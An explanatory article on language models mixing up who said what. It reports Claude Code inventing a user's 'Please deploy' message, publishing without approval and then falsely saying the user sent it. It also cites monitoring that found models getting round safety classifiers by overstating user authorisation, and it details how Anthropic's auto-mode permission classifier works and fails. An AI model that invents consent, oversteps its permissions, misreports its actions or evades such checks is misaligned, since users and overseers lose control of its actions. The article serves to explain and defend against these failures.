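Text models can take on the other speaker's role as well as their style. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations between AI agents, in three kinds of transaction and one advisory setting. It looked for "echoing", in which an agent abandons its assigned role and mirrors its partner. For example, an agent told to buy something might start talking like the seller.

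The rate of echoing depended on the model and the setting, and reached 70% in the worst case. Advanced reasoning models still echoed in 32.8% of conversations, and more reasoning effort didn't help. Echoing appeared as conversations grew longer, at seven or more agent turns. This is consistent with the model copying from its context, because every turn adds more of the partner's text. Having the agents use structured responses at selected points reduced echoing to 9%.

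Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that people steer a conversation in ways that another agent doesn't, so these rates may not apply to ordinary chats. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an ordinary request. It added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to each task in six existing benchmarks, such as "I think the issue is in" followed by the wrong place. The task and its correct solution stayed the same. The table shows scores without and with the suggestion for four of the five models tested.

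| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 88.8 → 65.8 | 91.4 → 67.2 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 67.4 → 36.0 | 67.4 → 53.9 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| Long programming tasks (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.8 → 37.2 | 61.5 → 63.0 | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 46.8 → 41.5 | 51.8 → 48.5 | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 |

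The largest relative drop was 46.7%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on terminal tasks. Adding a warning about such suggestions to the system instruction helped only partly. In the customer service tests, scores fell further when the simulated customer demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution.

The comparison between models is not entirely fair. On the terminal tasks, each Gemini model received wrong suggestions it had generated itself, while Claude and GPT received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model may be more likely to accept its own wrong suggestions than another model's.

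These agents may have correctly attributed the suggestions to the user and followed them anyway. Training on users' ratings can encourage this behavior, and better role recognition wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Instructions the user never gave

In January 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote a message in the programmer Gareth Dwyer's place and then insisted that he had sent it. Dwyer (2026) recounts in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* that he had asked the agent for the five worst typos or errors in a draft article. It found five and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It then published the draft with the typos.

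When Dwyer asked about this, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the errors and published the article again.

In another case, Claude had failed to finish a search for cheap flights. It asked Dwyer whether to search again for the missing routes, then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, writing "That's enough, thanks!" In the same answer, it made small talk about the prices and promised to check the remaining routes manually.

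In *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) returned to the subject in April with examples from other people. In one, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, then claimed the user had given this instruction. In another, it wrote "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval to save the changes to the code.

### What could have caused it

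Dwyer suspected the software around the model. If it had put Claude's internal reasoning under a user tag, Claude would have been correctly following a wrong label when it said Dwyer had sent the message. Such faults can be hard to find. When Anthropic investigated other complaints about Claude Code in the spring of 2026, it initially couldn't reproduce the problems through its own use of the product or its tests.

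The model may instead have written the sentence in its own message and later mistaken it for the user's. "Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, and the role probe experiments suggest that models identify speakers largely by style.

The model may have written the sentence because agent software doesn't always wait for the user to reply. A chat program normally runs the model only after the user sends a message, but an agent's software may also run it when a background job finishes. If the model had asked the user a question, it then starts a new message with that question still unanswered in the context. An answer is a natural continuation, so the model may write one.

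A training stage without a loss mask could make this more likely, because the model would have practiced writing users' messages. But models trained with a mask can write them too, so Dwyer's examples are not evidence of a missing mask. A missing mask alone also would not explain why Claude later attributed its own words to Dwyer.

In an update to the April article, Dwyer wrote that several readers doubted the software explanation. People had reported similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website, often when a conversation was near the maximum length the model could read. In *Bug Loop with Gemini Model*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that Gemini kept replying to its own messages without any new input, and Google referred the problem to its engineers. These reports make it less likely that a fault in Claude Code is the whole explanation,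 although other companies' software may have similar faults.

Claude's denial doesn't help decide between the explanations, because a model could give the same answer after reading a false tag or misreading a correct one. Screenshots don't settle it either, since they show what the program displayed, not the tokens the model received. The table lists evidence that would help.

| Possible cause | Tag on the invented message | Further test |
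|---|---|---|
| Software mislabels a message | User | Correct the tag and run the conversation again. The model should no longer attribute the message to the user. |
| Model misreads roles | Assistant | Rewrite the message in the assistant's style. The model should attribute it to the user less often. |
| Training without a mask | Assistant | Train two copies of a model, one with the mask and one without. The unmasked copy should write user messages more often. |

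Only the developer can run most of these tests on a closed model. A log of the exact input would be enough to distinguish mislabelling from the other two explanations.

A case from the coding tool Cursor shows that faults in the software and the model can occur together. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (RYSH233, 2026) describes a session with Claude Opus 4.7 in which the agent offered several options. Before RYSH233 had chosen one, a line appeared that began with "Human:" and a date, followed by "I choose B" in Chinese inside the tags Cursor puts around users' requests. The agent responded as if the user had made this choice.

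Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. Its software sometimes sent the model the message "Your previous response was interrupted. Continue from where you left off," even though the reply was complete. The model also repeated tags from its prompt in its output, and these could look like a real user message because the software hadn't marked them as plain text. Together, the bugs produced a loop that used up part of the customer's usage allowance. Cursor later said that the false continuation messages should be much less common in newer versions, but it had no date for fixing the invented user messages.

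Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs" in the company's automated tests. This category may cover more than invented user messages, so the result doesn't show how common Dwyer's problem is.

Anthropic also monitored its own staff's use of the model and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions. A long agent session can contain hundreds of completions, so the share of sessions affected could be considerably higher.

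### Why the user's turn matters to an agent

When a model invents a user message in an ordinary chat, it may only cause confusion. But an agent usually gets its authorization to publish a page, delete files or spend money from the user's messages. If the model writes that authorization itself, it can take a step the user never approved while appearing to follow instructions.

Some readers told Dwyer that he should have given the agent less access. Dwyer replied that this missed the point. People who work with an agent for months learn which mistakes it tends to make and set its access accordingly. An agent that invents its user's consent undermines that judgment, because the user may have relied on it to stop and ask.

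### Safeguards outside the model

Stopping at the end marker prevents the model from adding a message it might have written as the user. A program can also stop at the typed label "Human:", as some early chatbots did, which would catch invented messages like the one in Cursor. But this would also interrupt an assistant writing a play or an interview, and it would miss "That's enough, thanks!", which had no label. The software should tokenize users' text with special-token recognition turned off so that users can't forge role markers.

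The software can also record who sent each message and use this record to decide which messages can grant permission. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026), a review of the product's release notes from May 21 to July 19, describes several changes of this kind:

- A message passed on from another session no longer carries the user's permission.
- Scheduled tasks and automatic notifications from other services can assign work, but in auto mode they can't approve an action that is waiting for permission.
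- An agent can give a subagent, a helper that handles part of the work, a task but can't approve actions on the user's behalf.
- Notifications about background tasks now state that no human has given any input in the meantime.

The last change addresses cases where a model might answer its own question after a background job finishes. It depends on the model taking the notice into account, but a permission rule in the software can work even if the model has misidentified the speaker.

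A program can also ask the user to confirm an action outside the conversation, for example by clicking a button. A model can write "Please deploy", but it can't click the button by writing text. In early 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Dwyer had turned these requests off, so it could publish the draft without his confirmation.

Asking for approval too often makes this safeguard less effective. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approve 93% of requests, and many stop looking closely at what they approve. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to allow an action. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's text or the output of its tools. Anthropic leaves out the agent's text so that the agent can't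 persuade the classifier with a false claim, such as that the user has already agreed.

In Dwyer's first example, this classifier would have received a request to find typos, then a command to publish the article, with no approval in between, provided the software had recorded the invented message as the assistant's. If the software had recorded it as the user's, the message would have looked like a genuine instruction to publish.

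Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and errs toward blocking, and the second reasons about any action the first flags. The complete system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It failed to block 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The last figure is imprecise because the sample is small.

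In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't given it permission to force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. A system can correctly identify who sent a message and still misjudge what that person has agreed to.

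Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs. When it also received the agent's text and the tools' output, it did worse on actions that went beyond the user's wishes. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had clearly requested.

Auto mode is now the default on most Claude plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If the agent can't make progress after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

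A subagent receives the main agent's instruction as a user message, so every task looks as if the user had authorized it. Auto mode's classifier therefore checks a task when the main agent assigns it, while the record still shows that an agent chose it. The classifier also reviews the subagent's actions before the results go back to the main agent, in case something the subagent read has led it away from its task. If the classifier finds a problem in this review, it adds a warning to the results but doesn't discard them.
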